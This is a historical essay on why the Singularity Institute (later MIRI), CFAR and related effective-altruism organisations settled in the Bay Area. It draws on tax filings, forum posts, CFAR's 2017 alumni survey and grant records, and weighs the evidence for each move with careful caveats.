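The institute spent over a third of its budget on a residential programme, so it had an obvious reason to avoid one of the most expensive places in the United States. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader with no ties to the institute, raised the issue of location in *SIAI* (2011), his study of its tax filings from 2002 to 2009. He was impressed and decided to donate, but he noted that the institute relied heavily on a few big donors, had too little in reserve to cover a year's spending, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. His first suggestion was "Consider relocating to a cheaper part of the planet", because he thought researchers would probably have to accept low pay or none and so should live where money went further.

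One reader who commented on his study thought Vassar's salary, about $52,000 according to the filings, was too low for San Francisco or New York. Another passed on advice from programmer friends who had moved to San Francisco that anything under $90,000 would feel like subsistence. None of the four salaries Karnofsky recorded reached $90,000.

In a separate online discussion of the institute's pay, someone asked why it didn't "move to Thailand and save the world from there". Another participant replied that staff had to see collaborators, arrange the Summits and deal with donors, board members and the media in the United States. Constant travel would be a poor substitute, and the fares, lost time and jet lag would outweigh the savings. The questioner then said the suggestion hadn't been entirely serious. Two other participants had heard conflicting reports about whether the fellows programme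 was moving temporarily to Bali to save money.

The reply is persuasive about Thailand but much weaker as a defence of the Bay Area, because nearly everything in it would also have been true of a cheaper American city with a good airport. The Summit was held in New York in 2009, and Tallinn was donating from Estonia. Only the donors and collaborators who lived around San Francisco gave the institute a reason to be there in particular, and the reply includes none of their names.

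Thiel was the most important of them, and the risk of losing his support could have affected the decision. If a cheaper city had halved the $126,000 for room and board, the $63,000 saved would have been about a quarter of Thiel's gift. A move would then have lost money on average if it added more than about a 25% chance of losing that gift. Nobody has produced evidence that Thiel would have stopped giving, and lower salaries would have increased the saving. Still, a cautious manager could reasonably have decided against moving rather than take that risk.

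The job market may have been the best argument for staying, although nobody in the exchange mentioned it. The institute could afford only a handful of salaries, so a fellow who wanted to stay nearby after three months of free board usually needed to earn a living. A programmer could do that far more easily in Silicon Valley than in most cheaper places. Blume's plan to support interns from his wages depended on this job market.

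### Out of the house and into Berkeley

The institute left Santa Clara but moved only across the bay. On 9 November 2010, Jasen Murray (2010) told LessWrong readers in *Bye Bye Benton* that the programme was moving to a "larger and more permanent location in Berkeley". He warned that nothing was final, but said November would be the last month at the house regardless. He invited everyone to a farewell party on the 13th.

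Finding a permanent location took months. The traveller who asked about the house before his January visit learned that the programme had temporary arrangements and that he should contact Murray. The usual encyclopaedia account of the institute puts its offices "in 2011" in four apartments in downtown Berkeley. That detail comes from a radio report by Martin Kaste, which NPR broadcast on 11 January 2011. Kaste must have gathered his material by the first days of January, only weeks after the planned departure from Benton Street. The four apartments were therefore probably the temporary arrangements, and we can infer little from them about where the offices were for the rest of 2011.

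In February the institute told Karnofsky that it was thinking about upgrading its "living/working facilities". Murray announced a LessWrong meetup for the 26th at a communal-living project in Mountain View, near Santa Clara, which suggests that the institute did not yet have a suitable room of its own in Berkeley.

*Berkeley monthly meetup June 11th 7:00 PM* says that by June the institute had rented the large commercial space on the ground floor of 3045 Shattuck Avenue and the top-floor apartment, and asks guests not to disturb the neighbours in between. The building was two blocks from Ashby station, in the south of the city and about a mile from downtown, so it was not one of the places Kaste described.

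| Date | Premises | Occupants and use |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2009 to November 2010 | House, 3755 Benton Street, Santa Clara | Fellows lived and worked there |
| Around January 2011 | Four apartments in downtown Berkeley | The institute, probably as a stopgap |
| By June 2011 | 3045 Shattuck Avenue, south Berkeley | The institute, with a hall below and an apartment above |
| Early 2013 | Small office on the edge of Berkeley, address unknown | MIRI and CFAR |
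| From the end of June 2013 | Third floor, 2030 Addison Street, downtown Berkeley | MIRI and CFAR |

The fellows programme did not last long in its new city. Murray told Karnofsky that its current form would end in March 2011. Two courses in Berkeley followed. A "minicamp" ran from 28 May to 4 June, with the institute again paying for room and board, and a ten-week camp began shortly afterwards. The announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp*, presented the longer course as a change from over a year of Visiting Fellows. Fellows had chosen their own projects, whereas campers were to spend their time on exercises in mental skills, such as betting at the right odds, meditating, and making requests they knew people would refuse.

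One camper's blog, *The first four days* (2011), describes sessions on the Wednesday, Thursday and Friday before 12 June, or 8 to 10 June. The meetup at 3045 Shattuck Avenue was on Saturday 11 June. The camp may well have used the same building, though neither the blogger nor the meetup's organiser mentioned a connection.

The camps probably did less to turn visitors into residents than the house had, because everyone on a course arrives and leaves together, whereas a fellow on a rolling programme can put off leaving, as Blume did. Muehlhauser arrived in April 2011, after the fellowship programme was due to end, but later called himself a former Visiting Fellow, so either the programme or its name survived a little longer. By late May he was already an instructor at the minicamp.

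Murray resigned at the end of that summer to start a business. In his December appeal, Helm listed the two camps among the year's achievements, but the plans for 2012 did not include another camp or a residential programme. The institute was preparing to hand its rationality training to the organisation that became CFAR.

### Why Berkeley?

The only recorded reasons for choosing a site in Berkeley date from July 2013, more than two years after the institute moved there. For several months MIRI and CFAR had shared a "much-too-small office on the outskirts of Berkeley". That office was probably not 3045 Shattuck Avenue, which had a large hall, although two organisations could have outgrown that as well. At the end of June they took over the third floor of 2030 Addison Street. MIRI gave most of the credit for the deal to Helm, by then its deputy director.

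MIRI liked the new address because it was half a block from the Downtown Berkeley station and two blocks from the University of California's campus, where it hoped to meet professors and students. It also noted that Berkeley "conveniently" ranked fifth in the world for mathematics and first for mathematical logic. Sharing the address with CFAR let each group borrow the other's space, for example during MIRI's week-long research workshops, and would help their communities mix. MIRI could not yet receive unannounced visitors, whereas any LessWrong reader had been able to come to a party at the Benton Street house and eat for free.

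These are good reasons for moving from the edge of Berkeley to the centre, but they explain much less about why the institute crossed the bay in 2010. CFAR did not exist then. The university did, but the institute had not yet narrowed its work to technical research. Its fellows in 2010 and early 2011 divided their time between decision theory, the question of why we have found no evidence of aliens, and other tasks as needed, so a famous logic department would have been less useful to them. MIRI's word "conveniently" also seems to describe a bonus rather than a plan.

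Access to the train is a likelier motive for both moves. BART, the region's rapid-transit railway, did not reach Santa Clara, while the building on Shattuck Avenue and the later office were each a short walk from a station. The difference would have been noticeable to a household with one car and, at first, only one driver. Guests noticed it too. Under Murray's notice of the farewell party, one reader asked for a lift from San Francisco, another asked for one from Berkeley, and a third congratulated the institute on "successfully leaving" Santa Clara.

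Berkeley had LessWrong readers before it had the institute. According to *Berkeley LW Meetup Saturday November 6*, about 20 people came to the October 2010 meetup, where they met at a Starbucks near the university and then went to dinner. The organiser already called these meetups a tradition. If the institute moved to be near such people, it was following its readers at this step, and the usual account of a community forming around an organisation gets the order partly wrong. The evidence is thin, though, because 20 people is a small group, there is no comparable count for the Santa Clara meetups, and some of the 20 may have been in the area because of the institute.

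No known document from 2010 explains why the institute chose Berkeley. The train, the readers and the university are all inferred reasons, and the university is the most likely of the three to be a later justification. Murray mentioned only size and permanence, which a bigger house in San Jose could also have offered.

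## Participant surveys: the Center for Applied Rationality and the people it drew to the Bay Area

The evidence about the fellows who lived on Benton Street is mostly individual stories. CFAR, one of the two early organisations, asked its participants whether they had moved to the Bay Area because of its work. Their answers are the nearest thing to a count of the people it drew there, although CFAR collected them for another purpose and about half of the people it asked did not reply.

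### From "Rationality Org" to CFAR

Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces CFAR to articles of incorporation for the Feynman Foundation, written on 18 July 2011 during the institute's ten-week camp in Berkeley. People at the institute called the project "Rationality Org" or "Rationality Group". The institute announced the final name on 8 May 2012 in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), a page that was later retitled to use the institute's new name. The foundation changed its legal name to match in July.

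Critch writes in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* that he founded the organization in Berkeley between 2011 and 2012 with Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith, who also goes by Valentine. Galef was president until the end of 2016, when Salamon, who had been executive director, succeeded her.

Accounts of the motive differ slightly. According to a *New York Times* article that Rice and Naik quote, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this. Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, recalls starting at Yudkowsky's suggestion and wanting to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated. Such a community, unlike a course in clear thinking, needs its members to live near each other at least some of the time. She wrote this 13 years later, after she had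 become critical of CFAR's early years, and she may have come to see the community as more central than it seemed in 2012.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky said that MIRI held research workshops and tried to "factor out community growth stuff to CFAR as much as possible", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). From then on, CFAR was largely responsible for bringing in new people.

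One of CFAR's later directors had probably lived in the house in Santa Clara. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists a Michael Blume on the board in 2022, and MIRI named a Michael Blume among eight donors who provided $115,000 in matching funds in December 2012. He is almost certainly the former physics student who in 2010 hoped to support interns on a programmer's salary. If so, he carried out a version of that plan, and the institute recovered some of what it had spent on housing him.

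### Four and a half days in a shared house

CFAR's workshop format has barely changed since the early years. According to CFAR's answers to common questions, applicants first have an interview, usually 10 to 15 minutes long. About 25 participants arrive on a Tuesday or Wednesday evening for an opening session, and four full days follow. Breakfast starts at 8 a.m. and scheduled activities end at 9 or 9:30 p.m. *More details on CFAR's new workshops* describes roughly eight hours of teaching a day. Participants eat together and generally sleep in shared rooms, and for most classes the staff split them into three groups of about eight. After the workshop, each participant gets four coaching calls with a staff member.

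The classes teach techniques for everyday thinking. A "trigger-action plan" ties a specific cue to a specific act, an idea CFAR took from psychologists' work on implementation intentions. In "goal factoring", participants list the goals an activity serves and look for a better way to meet each one. From 2012 to 2020 a workshop cost $3,900, including room and board. CFAR now charges on a sliding scale based on income.

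Much of the effect came from spending time with the other people there. Salamon writes that the staff designed the workshops to help people make friends, and that many guests told her they hadn't managed to make any in the decade or more since college. She also saw people become able, at least briefly, to reconsider things they had taken for granted, such as their careers. CFAR recommends the workshops to students and to people who are starting or changing careers, and half of its participants are between 22 and 30. Such people are the easiest to persuade to move, but many would soon have moved somewhere anyway.

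Most workshops took place in the Bay Area, though CFAR has also run them in Austin, Boston, Melbourne, New York, Oxford, Prague and Seattle. Participants usually came from at least three continents, so many of them must have visited the region to attend and got to know the people they shared a house with.

The figures below come from Rice and Naik and from CFAR's list of its AI programmes. Rice and Naik took the counts for 2013 to 2017 from CFAR's own reviews. The 2017 count leaves out a workshop for MIRI researchers and a three-day workshop before an effective altruism conference. The three-day workshop had 14 participants, according to *CFAR 2017 Retrospective*.

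| Year | Main workshops | Programmes connected with AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 "minicamps" | First summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers |
| 2013 | 7 | Summer camp |
| 2014 | 9 | Summer camp |
| 2015 | 4 | Summer camp; MIRI Summer Fellows |
| 2016 | No annual review | Summer camp; a workshop for machine learning researchers |
| 2017 | 8 | Summer camp; AI Summer Fellows; the workshop for MIRI researchers |
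| 2018 | No count | Summer camp; 8 AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops |

CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). Salamon puts the number of guests at about 1,900.

### Recruiting for MIRI

The summer camp, SPARC, is in the right-hand column because of what the institute hoped to get from it. In its April 2012 progress report, the institute described the camp both as part of the effort to spin off a rationality organisation and as "a major step forward" in finding young mathematicians for its own research. The first camp met at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2012.

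The link tightened in July 2015, when CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which lasted nearly three weeks. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had doubts about CFAR's management and thought it had improved little in two years, but Rice and Naik quote its view that this programme had been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". In December 2016 Salamon announced a change of emphasis for the whole organisation in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. CFAR and MIRI began their workshops for computer scientists in February 2018, combining rationality classes with sessions on forecasting and on where the technical problems of AI safety lie.

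In its press kit, CFAR gave a broader official mission, "Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future". Leah, an instructor for a year, recalled that some colleagues saw the job as the best thing they could do against existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. She did not see it that way, and told people she taught "defensive driving for your brain".

Salamon, one of those colleagues, wrote in 2025 that most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they otherwise thought it would help with AI risk. At workshops she paid most attention to guests who might do good work on AI safety, then to likely donors, organisers and people who would spread the community's culture. Her account is easier to believe because it is damaging for a founder to admit. It also suggests that the people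 she most wanted to attract had the most reason to move to Berkeley, where MIRI was based.

### The 2017 Impact Report

By mid-2017, CFAR wanted to know what its alumni had gone on to do, especially about AI risk, and what they would have done without CFAR. Its *2017 Impact Report* (CFAR 2017) gives the results of a survey it sent to all alumni in May 2016 and, in updated form, in June 2017, when there were 894 of them. About half of them, roughly 450, filled it in.

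The survey asked whether people thought CFAR had increased their positive impact on the world and, if so, what they were doing differently and how CFAR had brought that about. CFAR's staff then read each person's answers and judged three things:

1. whether the person's current path was high-impact
2. whether it was substantially better than their old path
3. whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

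Anyone who met all three conditions had an "increase in expected impact", or IEI. Plans could count as well as achievements if the person was taking concrete steps. Donors usually had to have given at least $5,000 to effective charities, at least $5,000 more than before, and at least $5,000 more than they would have given without CFAR. Plans to give 5% of their income could also meet the minimum.

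Staff found 159 alumni with an IEI, including a few they added after talking with them. That is 18% of all alumni, or about 35% of those who answered the survey.

| Main kind of work | People with an IEI |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| On the way to a technical career in AI safety | 28 |
| Other effective altruist work or career plans | 27 |
| Effective altruist or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
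| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| MIRI, as staff or collaborators | 15 |
| CFAR and its summer camps | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

CFAR then looked for traits that separated these 159 people from the other respondents. Moving to the Bay Area was one of the three strongest, with 29% of the IEI group saying they had moved there "due to CFAR", against 7% of the rest. Another was volunteering at CFAR or attending a workshop for alumni since April 2015, which 35% of the IEI group had done, against 7% of the rest. The third was earlier involvement in effective altruism or the rationalist community. Of the people who were involved before they came to CFAR, 32% ended up with an IEI, compared with 14% of newcomers.

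Staff also rated the size of each increase from 0.1 to 10. The three traits still predicted the result, and programmes devoted to AI did about 3.3 times as well as ordinary workshops. But the ratings were a first attempt, and CFAR thought the real differences between people spanned a factor of more than a hundred, so the 3.3 figure is less precise than it looks.

### How many people moved

*The SF Bay Area*, the LessWrong reference page, mentions the finding about moving in explaining how the region became a hub. But the finding is about which alumni had more impact, and moving could strongly predict impact even if only a few alumni moved. The number who moved matters more to the hub's growth.

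CFAR did not publish that number, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. Twenty-nine per cent of 159 is about 46 people, and 7% of the roughly 290 other respondents is about 20. By mid-2017, about 66 alumni, or 15% of respondents, had moved to the Bay Area and gave CFAR as the reason. If nonrespondents had moved at the lower rate of 7%, they would add about 30, for a total of nearly 100.

Either figure is large compared with the 15 readers of the institute's first summer in Santa Clara. But these people only said they moved because of CFAR. Some would surely have moved to the Bay Area within a year or two without it, since a 25-year-old programmer who reads LessWrong has several reasons to move there. Some of the 66 may also have left by the time they answered, or soon after.

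The survey also came too early to cover everyone. The 894 alumni as of June 2017 were fewer than half of the 1,900 guests Salamon counted by 2025. The workshops most directly aimed at recruitment, those for computer scientists, had not yet begun.

### Did moving make the difference?

CFAR warned against treating its predictors as causes. It pointed out that people who are especially excited about rationality and effective altruism may be more likely to attend several events, move to the Bay Area and have a high impact. The 32% and 14% figures for earlier involvement support this explanation, because they show that people who were already committed when they arrived did better.

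Both measures also depended on people giving CFAR credit. To have an IEI, a person had to persuade CFAR's staff that CFAR had played a significant role in a change of path, and to count as a mover, they had to say that they moved because of CFAR. People inclined to credit CFAR would tend to meet both criteria, while someone who moved to Berkeley for a job at MIRI and didn't think CFAR had much to do with it would meet neither. The two measures would therefore have been correlated to some extent even if living in the Bay Area had made no difference to anyone's work.

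The scoring may also have favoured jobs that were mainly in the Bay Area. MIRI and CFAR's own programmes account for 28 of the 159 people. If, as an extreme case, all 28 moved because of CFAR to take up that work, then only 18 of the remaining 131 people moved. That is 14%, still twice the rate among other respondents but far below 29%. Treating the 19 people at other effective altruist and AI organisations the same way would account for all 46 movers. These assumptions overstate how many people moved for work, because CFAR's examples of those organisations include DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London, and some of MIRI's collaborators never moved. Still, job offers alone could explain much of the gap. In those cases people would have moved because of the job, so the move would not have caused their impact.

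Missing answers probably widened the gap too. About 110 people, a quarter of those surveyed, went into the "no IEI" group only because they had written too little for staff to judge. People in a hurry may also have skipped the question about moving. If none of the 110 reported a move, all 20 movers in the "no IEI" group came from the other 180 people, who clearly had no IEI. Their rate of moving would then be 11%, compared with 7% for the whole group.

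None of these corrections eliminates the gap under plausible assumptions. Alumni who moved because of CFAR probably ended up in high-impact work, as CFAR defined it, more often than those who did not. The survey can't show how much of this difference came from living in the Bay Area and how much from being the sort of person who would move there.

A proper comparison would have randomly admitted some of the applicants CFAR was willing to accept, then checked a few years later where both groups lived and what they did. CFAR did randomise admissions once, in the summer of 2012, and followed people up a year later, but the study was too small to show much. If 15% of those admitted moved to the Bay Area and 5% of those turned away did so anyway, a trial with about 140 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. CFAR ran six workshops between February and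 June 2017, enough to supply the admitted group. But it would also have had to turn away about 140 suitable people, which would be difficult for an organisation that exists to find rare talent.

That trial would test whether workshops caused people to move, but not whether moving increased their impact. Testing that would require comparing people who moved with people who were equally keen to go but could not, such as foreign alumni who had a job offer but lost the lottery for an American work visa. Someone who did not know where each person lived would have to score both groups' work.

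### What individual cases add

CFAR's interviews were a more careful attempt at the same problem. In July 2017 it approached 29 of its highest-impact alumni, chosen partly because its influence on them looked plausible, and asked those who agreed to talk what the "counterfactual you", who had never met CFAR, would be doing. The question was shrewd because people who wanted to be agreeable could say they would have done something worthwhile anyway, rather than flatter CFAR. Two of the 29 did not respond or did not want a profile. CFAR set aside five of the other 27, about one in five, because it seemed not to have affected their paths much.

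Twelve of the 22 alumni who remained worked directly on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. Staff had also marked most of the 22 as unusually promising when they arrived. For this group, at least, CFAR seems to have helped people pursue a direction they were already taking, and Yudkowsky's essays and MIRI probably deserve much of the credit for leading them to it.

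Benya Fallenstein, whose case CFAR described at length, fits this pattern. She was studying in Vienna and already collaborating with MIRI, which had discussed hiring her full-time, but she was very hesitant for reasons she found hard to put into words. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she and a CFAR staff member used goal factoring and other techniques to work out why leaving her doctoral programme felt so bad. The problems turned out to be fixable, and she made plans to join MIRI. Its executive director, Nate Soares, later credited her with much of MIRI's success in turning to technical research. MIRI had given her the job and the reason to come to Berkeley, and CFAR had helped her resolve her hesitation. Both organisations could fairly count her as a recruit, so she would appear in both totals.

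CFAR also attracted people who did not come for a job. In *I've Moved*, McCluskey (2013) told readers of his investment blog that he now lived in Berkeley, "partly to be closer to" CFAR and the interesting people around it. Later recollections can't replace a statement like this, since he wrote it at the time and had nothing to gain by it. He did not mention where he had lived before, so he may have moved only a short distance.

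CFAR's influence did not always lead people to California. Salamon recalls that guests moved "to the Bay (or somewhere else)" to work at MIRI, help found the Future of Life Institute or do other things. The institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, developed around Boston.

### Pause and return

CFAR acquired a permanent venue in early 2018. It owns a property in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, which gives it a reason to keep holding workshops in the region, whatever first brought it there. It ran no fundraiser in 2018 because of a controversy over how a volunteer council of alumni had handled allegations of sexual harassment against a member of the community.

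The pandemic stopped the workshops. In June 2020 CFAR announced a sabbatical, and by September it was trying individual coaching instead. Salamon had meanwhile come to doubt the whole approach, including her efforts to recruit for MIRI. The break lasted about five years, although at some point CFAR offered free experimental workshops in Prague, advertised in *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall*.

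CFAR resumed public workshops in June 2025 with a short one in Berkeley, announced in *CFAR is running an experimental mini-workshop (June 2-6, Berkeley CA)!*. It then scheduled full-length pilots in California that November and near Austin, Texas, the following January. It now asks people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid implying that it is the only one. Its instructors all work very part-time, and about two-thirds of the teaching is classic material.

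Salamon says that CFAR no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety or to persuade them about AI policy. In doing so, it gives up the argument that used to bring in most of its donations. At the end of 2025 she had no proven plan for funding CFAR. As a last resort, it could sell the Bodega Bay property and operate on the proceeds for a few years, but she would rather close CFAR than return to the old approach.

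Not everyone trusts the change. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was its curriculum director, commented under the announcement of the pilot workshops that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He wrote that in his time some staff had agendas that they often did not disclose and that could come before a participant's interests, though he thought this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants. He gave few details, and Salamon reports that most of the people she heard from were pleased to see the workshops return. However, his complaint about CFAR's past overlaps a good deal with her own account of it.

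Davis_Kingsley and pregreene (2026) invited applications on 3 December 2026, in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, for the next workshop, which will be held in the Bay Area from 23 to 27 March 2027. Its roughly four and a half days will have most classes in the first half and time in the second for fitting the new skills into everyday life. They hope it will feel like a small convention for "rationalist hobbyists". Their invitation does not mention AI.

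## Organisational histories: who came later and what tied them to the first groups

Most people never write down why they moved, so CFAR had to survey its alumni to find out. Organisations usually explain their moves because their donors want to know the purpose. GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives advice on high-impact careers, both gave reasons for moving to the Bay Area, and neither mentioned MIRI or CFAR. For the smaller groups that worked most closely with MIRI, the evidence is mostly about money, staff and inherited projects.

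### GiveWell follows a donor

GiveWell was based in New York when it met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, in 2011. The couple planned to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes through a new foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April. In June 2012 GiveWell announced that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, though each kept full control of its own money. They would share a list of priorities, divide up the work and handle funding requests through one process. They were also trying out joint screening of job applicants. This arrangement required close coordination, and "for this and other reasons" GiveWell planned to move to the Bay Area.

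The move was complete by February 2013, according to GiveWell (2013). GiveWell then had five full-time employees and one part-time employee, who shared an office in San Francisco with Good Ventures. At some point Good Ventures held the lease and donated GiveWell's share of it. In 2012 Good Ventures had given $2 million to GiveWell's top charities, nearly a quarter of the roughly $8.5 million GiveWell directed to charities that year.

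GiveWell also hoped to meet other donors. Several supporters had told it that major donors would be easier to reach in San Francisco than in New York, and GiveWell's *Self-evaluation* gives its reasons for thinking they might be right. Rich New Yorkers often sat on several boards and had already settled on their causes. GiveWell's best contacts in finance knew few other major donors, while its best contacts in Silicon Valley knew many. It thought the local culture might also be friendlier to transparency and "rational altruism".

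GiveWell was not sure of any of this, but argued that it didn't need to be. It already knew what its East Coast network could do and could maintain that network through visits, so moving might bring in many large donors and would do little harm if it proved a mistake. GiveWell also judged that its San Francisco network was already about as strong as its East Coast one, even though it had never been based in San Francisco.

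GiveWell is unlikely to have moved across the country to be near the Singularity Institute, since it announced its plan about seven weeks after Karnofsky publicly argued against recommending the institute.

The institute's circle may still have contributed to that surprisingly strong network in San Francisco. GiveWell did not say who was in the network, but some of GiveWell's followers had been asking about the institute since at least 2010. Karnofsky also knew some of the institute's supporters. Timelines records that he corresponded with Jaan Tallinn about the institute's work in May and June 2011, and that Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was present for their first telephone call.

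GiveWell's move closely resembles the institute's move in 2005. Both were tiny nonprofits that went to the Bay Area partly to be near people with money, much of it from the internet industry. If each was drawn by that wealth independently, the institute's earlier arrival does little to explain GiveWell's.

### Whether the money followed the place

GiveWell Labs was a GiveWell project that looked for good causes beyond GiveWell's usual charities. According to an editor's note on Karnofsky's *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013* (2013), the project later operated as Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker, which Karnofsky led for a time, became MIRI's main institutional funder.

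| Date | Grant to MIRI | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | General support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| Undated | $150,000 | Retraining people for work on AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support |
| **Total** | **$14,756,250** | |

The records differ on the size of the last grant. The table uses Open Philanthropy's figure, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives $6,243,750, which is $1.46 million less. Good Ventures usually paid the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so another donor may have paid the difference. The larger figure fits the total of "over $14.7 million" that EA Forum gives as of July 2022. That total also implies that MIRI received no other large grant from Open Philanthropy in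 the two years after February 2020. By July 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $900,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $670,000, so about nine-tenths of the money from these three funders came from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy was initially cautious about MIRI. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* announces the first $500,000 but notes "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other approaches to AI safety, and it had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. It also worried that a larger grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, because it had made few other grants in the field.

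Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains why it gave more than seven times as much 14 months later. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical about the research overall, but now saw a real chance that the work would prove extremely valuable. It had also made more grants to other AI safety projects, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less.

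Neither explanation includes MIRI's location. MIRI had been in the Bay Area for 11 years when it received the first grant, so it can't have moved there for this money. It might have benefited from having a big funder nearby, since people trust each other more easily when they meet often. But Karnofsky had interviewed the institute's staff in 2011, when GiveWell was still in New York, and the meeting had not led to a recommendation.

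GiveWell followed Good Ventures to San Francisco, and some of Good Ventures' money later went to MIRI, which was already across the bay. Given that order, Open Philanthropy's grants did not create the cluster, although they probably helped it grow. The 2017 grant was $1.25 million a year and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. That implies a budget of around $2.5 million, five times what the institute was spending in early 2011.

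Some of the money also paid to bring people in. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships among the planned activities, alongside research. These programmes succeeded the house on Benton Street. The large grant meant MIRI could afford many more guests, and some of them would have stayed. Open Philanthropy also funded CFAR.

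Open Philanthropy also funded people outside California. The annual review that 80,000 Hours prepared in December 2018 describes a doctor who had moved into research on biological risks at the Future of Humanity Institute, with Open Philanthropy paying for her doctorate at Oxford. A grantmaker willing to fund people in both California and Oxford gives them little financial reason to prefer one.

### 80,000 Hours arrives, and leaves

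80,000 Hours was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity that supports the movement. The 80,000 Hours team, about five people, lived in the Bay Area from June to September 2015 while taking part in Y Combinator, a programme that trains and funds start-ups. The team's spending rose by 60% to about £182,000 in the year to May 2016, mainly because of the one-off costs of the trip.

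80,000 Hours decided to move back to the Bay Area permanently. It told supporters that the talent pool and "ecosystem" would make it easier to grow quickly in the long term, that the Bay Area had "become the most active hub for effective altruism", and that the organisation had many contacts in the start-up world through Y Combinator (80,000 Hours, 2016). The trustees had approved the move by May 2016. Everyone on the team had a visa by April 2017, according to a review quoted in *The SF Bay Area*.

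This is the clearest case of an organisation moving to the region because similar people were already there. By 2016 those people included the staff of MIRI, CFAR and GiveWell, along with the readers and workshop guests MIRI and CFAR had attracted. MIRI and CFAR therefore probably had some indirect influence on the decision, but how much is unknown. Two of the three stated reasons, the talent pool and the start-up contacts, would have applied in some form without them.

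80,000 Hours also planned to bring all its full-time staff together in a single Bay Area office. In its annual review, it blamed some of its unfinished work on having too many priorities at once, a problem made worse by having staff in different offices (80,000 Hours, 2016). Two years later, its priorities for 2019 included relocating to London.

Benjamin Todd, who had led the organisation through both moves, called the move to California a mistake in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded with him and his colleague Rob Wiblin in June 2022. The main expected benefit was easier hiring, but in two years the organisation hired only one American, Howie Lempel, and it was seriously considering several British candidates. Todd guessed that the Bay Area had perhaps 1.3 times as many suitable people as the cluster around London, Oxford and Cambridge, but his team knew far more people in Britain,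 which cancelled out the advantage. The organisation's links with Silicon Valley also faded after it finished Y Combinator.

The movement's 2020 survey suggests that the two pools were of similar size. About 100 of its 1,163 respondents lived in the Bay Area, compared with about 130 in London and Oxford combined (80 and 50 respectively). Survey respondents are only a rough proxy for potential hires.

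Todd was also unhappy in Berkeley, where he knew almost nobody who didn't work in effective altruism. He had expected the move to be worse for him personally, but not by as much as it was. The concentration of people with the same interest made Berkeley a hub for the movement, but also a narrow place to live for someone who had left other friends behind.

The organisation was about to sign a five-year contract for an office in San Francisco when Lempel asked why, given that several of the staff didn't want to stay. They polled the team, reviewed recent hiring and found that most people preferred London. Before they left England, Wiblin had predicted that they would regret the move and would by then be too committed to leave. They did regret it but were still able to leave, though they might not have been if Lempel had asked his question a few months later.

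A lease, a set of visas and an unfamiliar tax system are examples of path dependence because they make a place harder to leave without making it any better. 80,000 Hours dealt with these obstacles twice within about three years. Todd thought the organisation could have had many of the benefits of moving by spending one to three months a year in the Bay Area, though he added that getting to know people there had led to Lempel's appointment, which might have justified the move on its own.

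### Closer ties

Some smaller groups had firmer links to MIRI than GiveWell or 80,000 Hours did. AI Impacts, which researches questions such as how AI might develop and what risks it could bring, received a two-year, $100,000 grant from Open Philanthropy "via the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", renewing support first given in December 2016. Small projects without their own legal status often receive money through an established charity, so MIRI was probably providing the legal and financial structure for AI Impacts. This would have made the project easier to start and given it a practical reason to stay close to MIRI, although the arrangement did not require them to be in the same place.

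In 2017 a new team in Berkeley began reviving LessWrong, which had lost many of its writers. The site was the team's link to the early institute. Because a website can be run from anywhere, that link explains what the team worked on better than where its members lived.

CEA also had an office in Berkeley for a while. Its connection with the early institute was through Amy Willey Labenz, a member of staff who had been the Singularity Institute's chief operating officer and had produced its Summits. She organised the movement's EA Global conferences in some years, and Timelines suggests that these conferences inherited some of the Summit's character. Her career is an example of how experience gained at the institute passed to a later organisation after the Summit was sold, but it doesn't explain why CEA opened the office.

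The table covers the moves and links described so far. A dash means only that the evidence here gives no answer.

| Organisation | In the Bay Area | Earlier base | Stated reason for coming | Documented tie to MIRI or CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | From February 2013 | New York | Work with Good Ventures; reach more donors | None in its reasons for moving |
| Open Philanthropy | Grew out of GiveWell | – | – | Money: grants to MIRI from 2016 |
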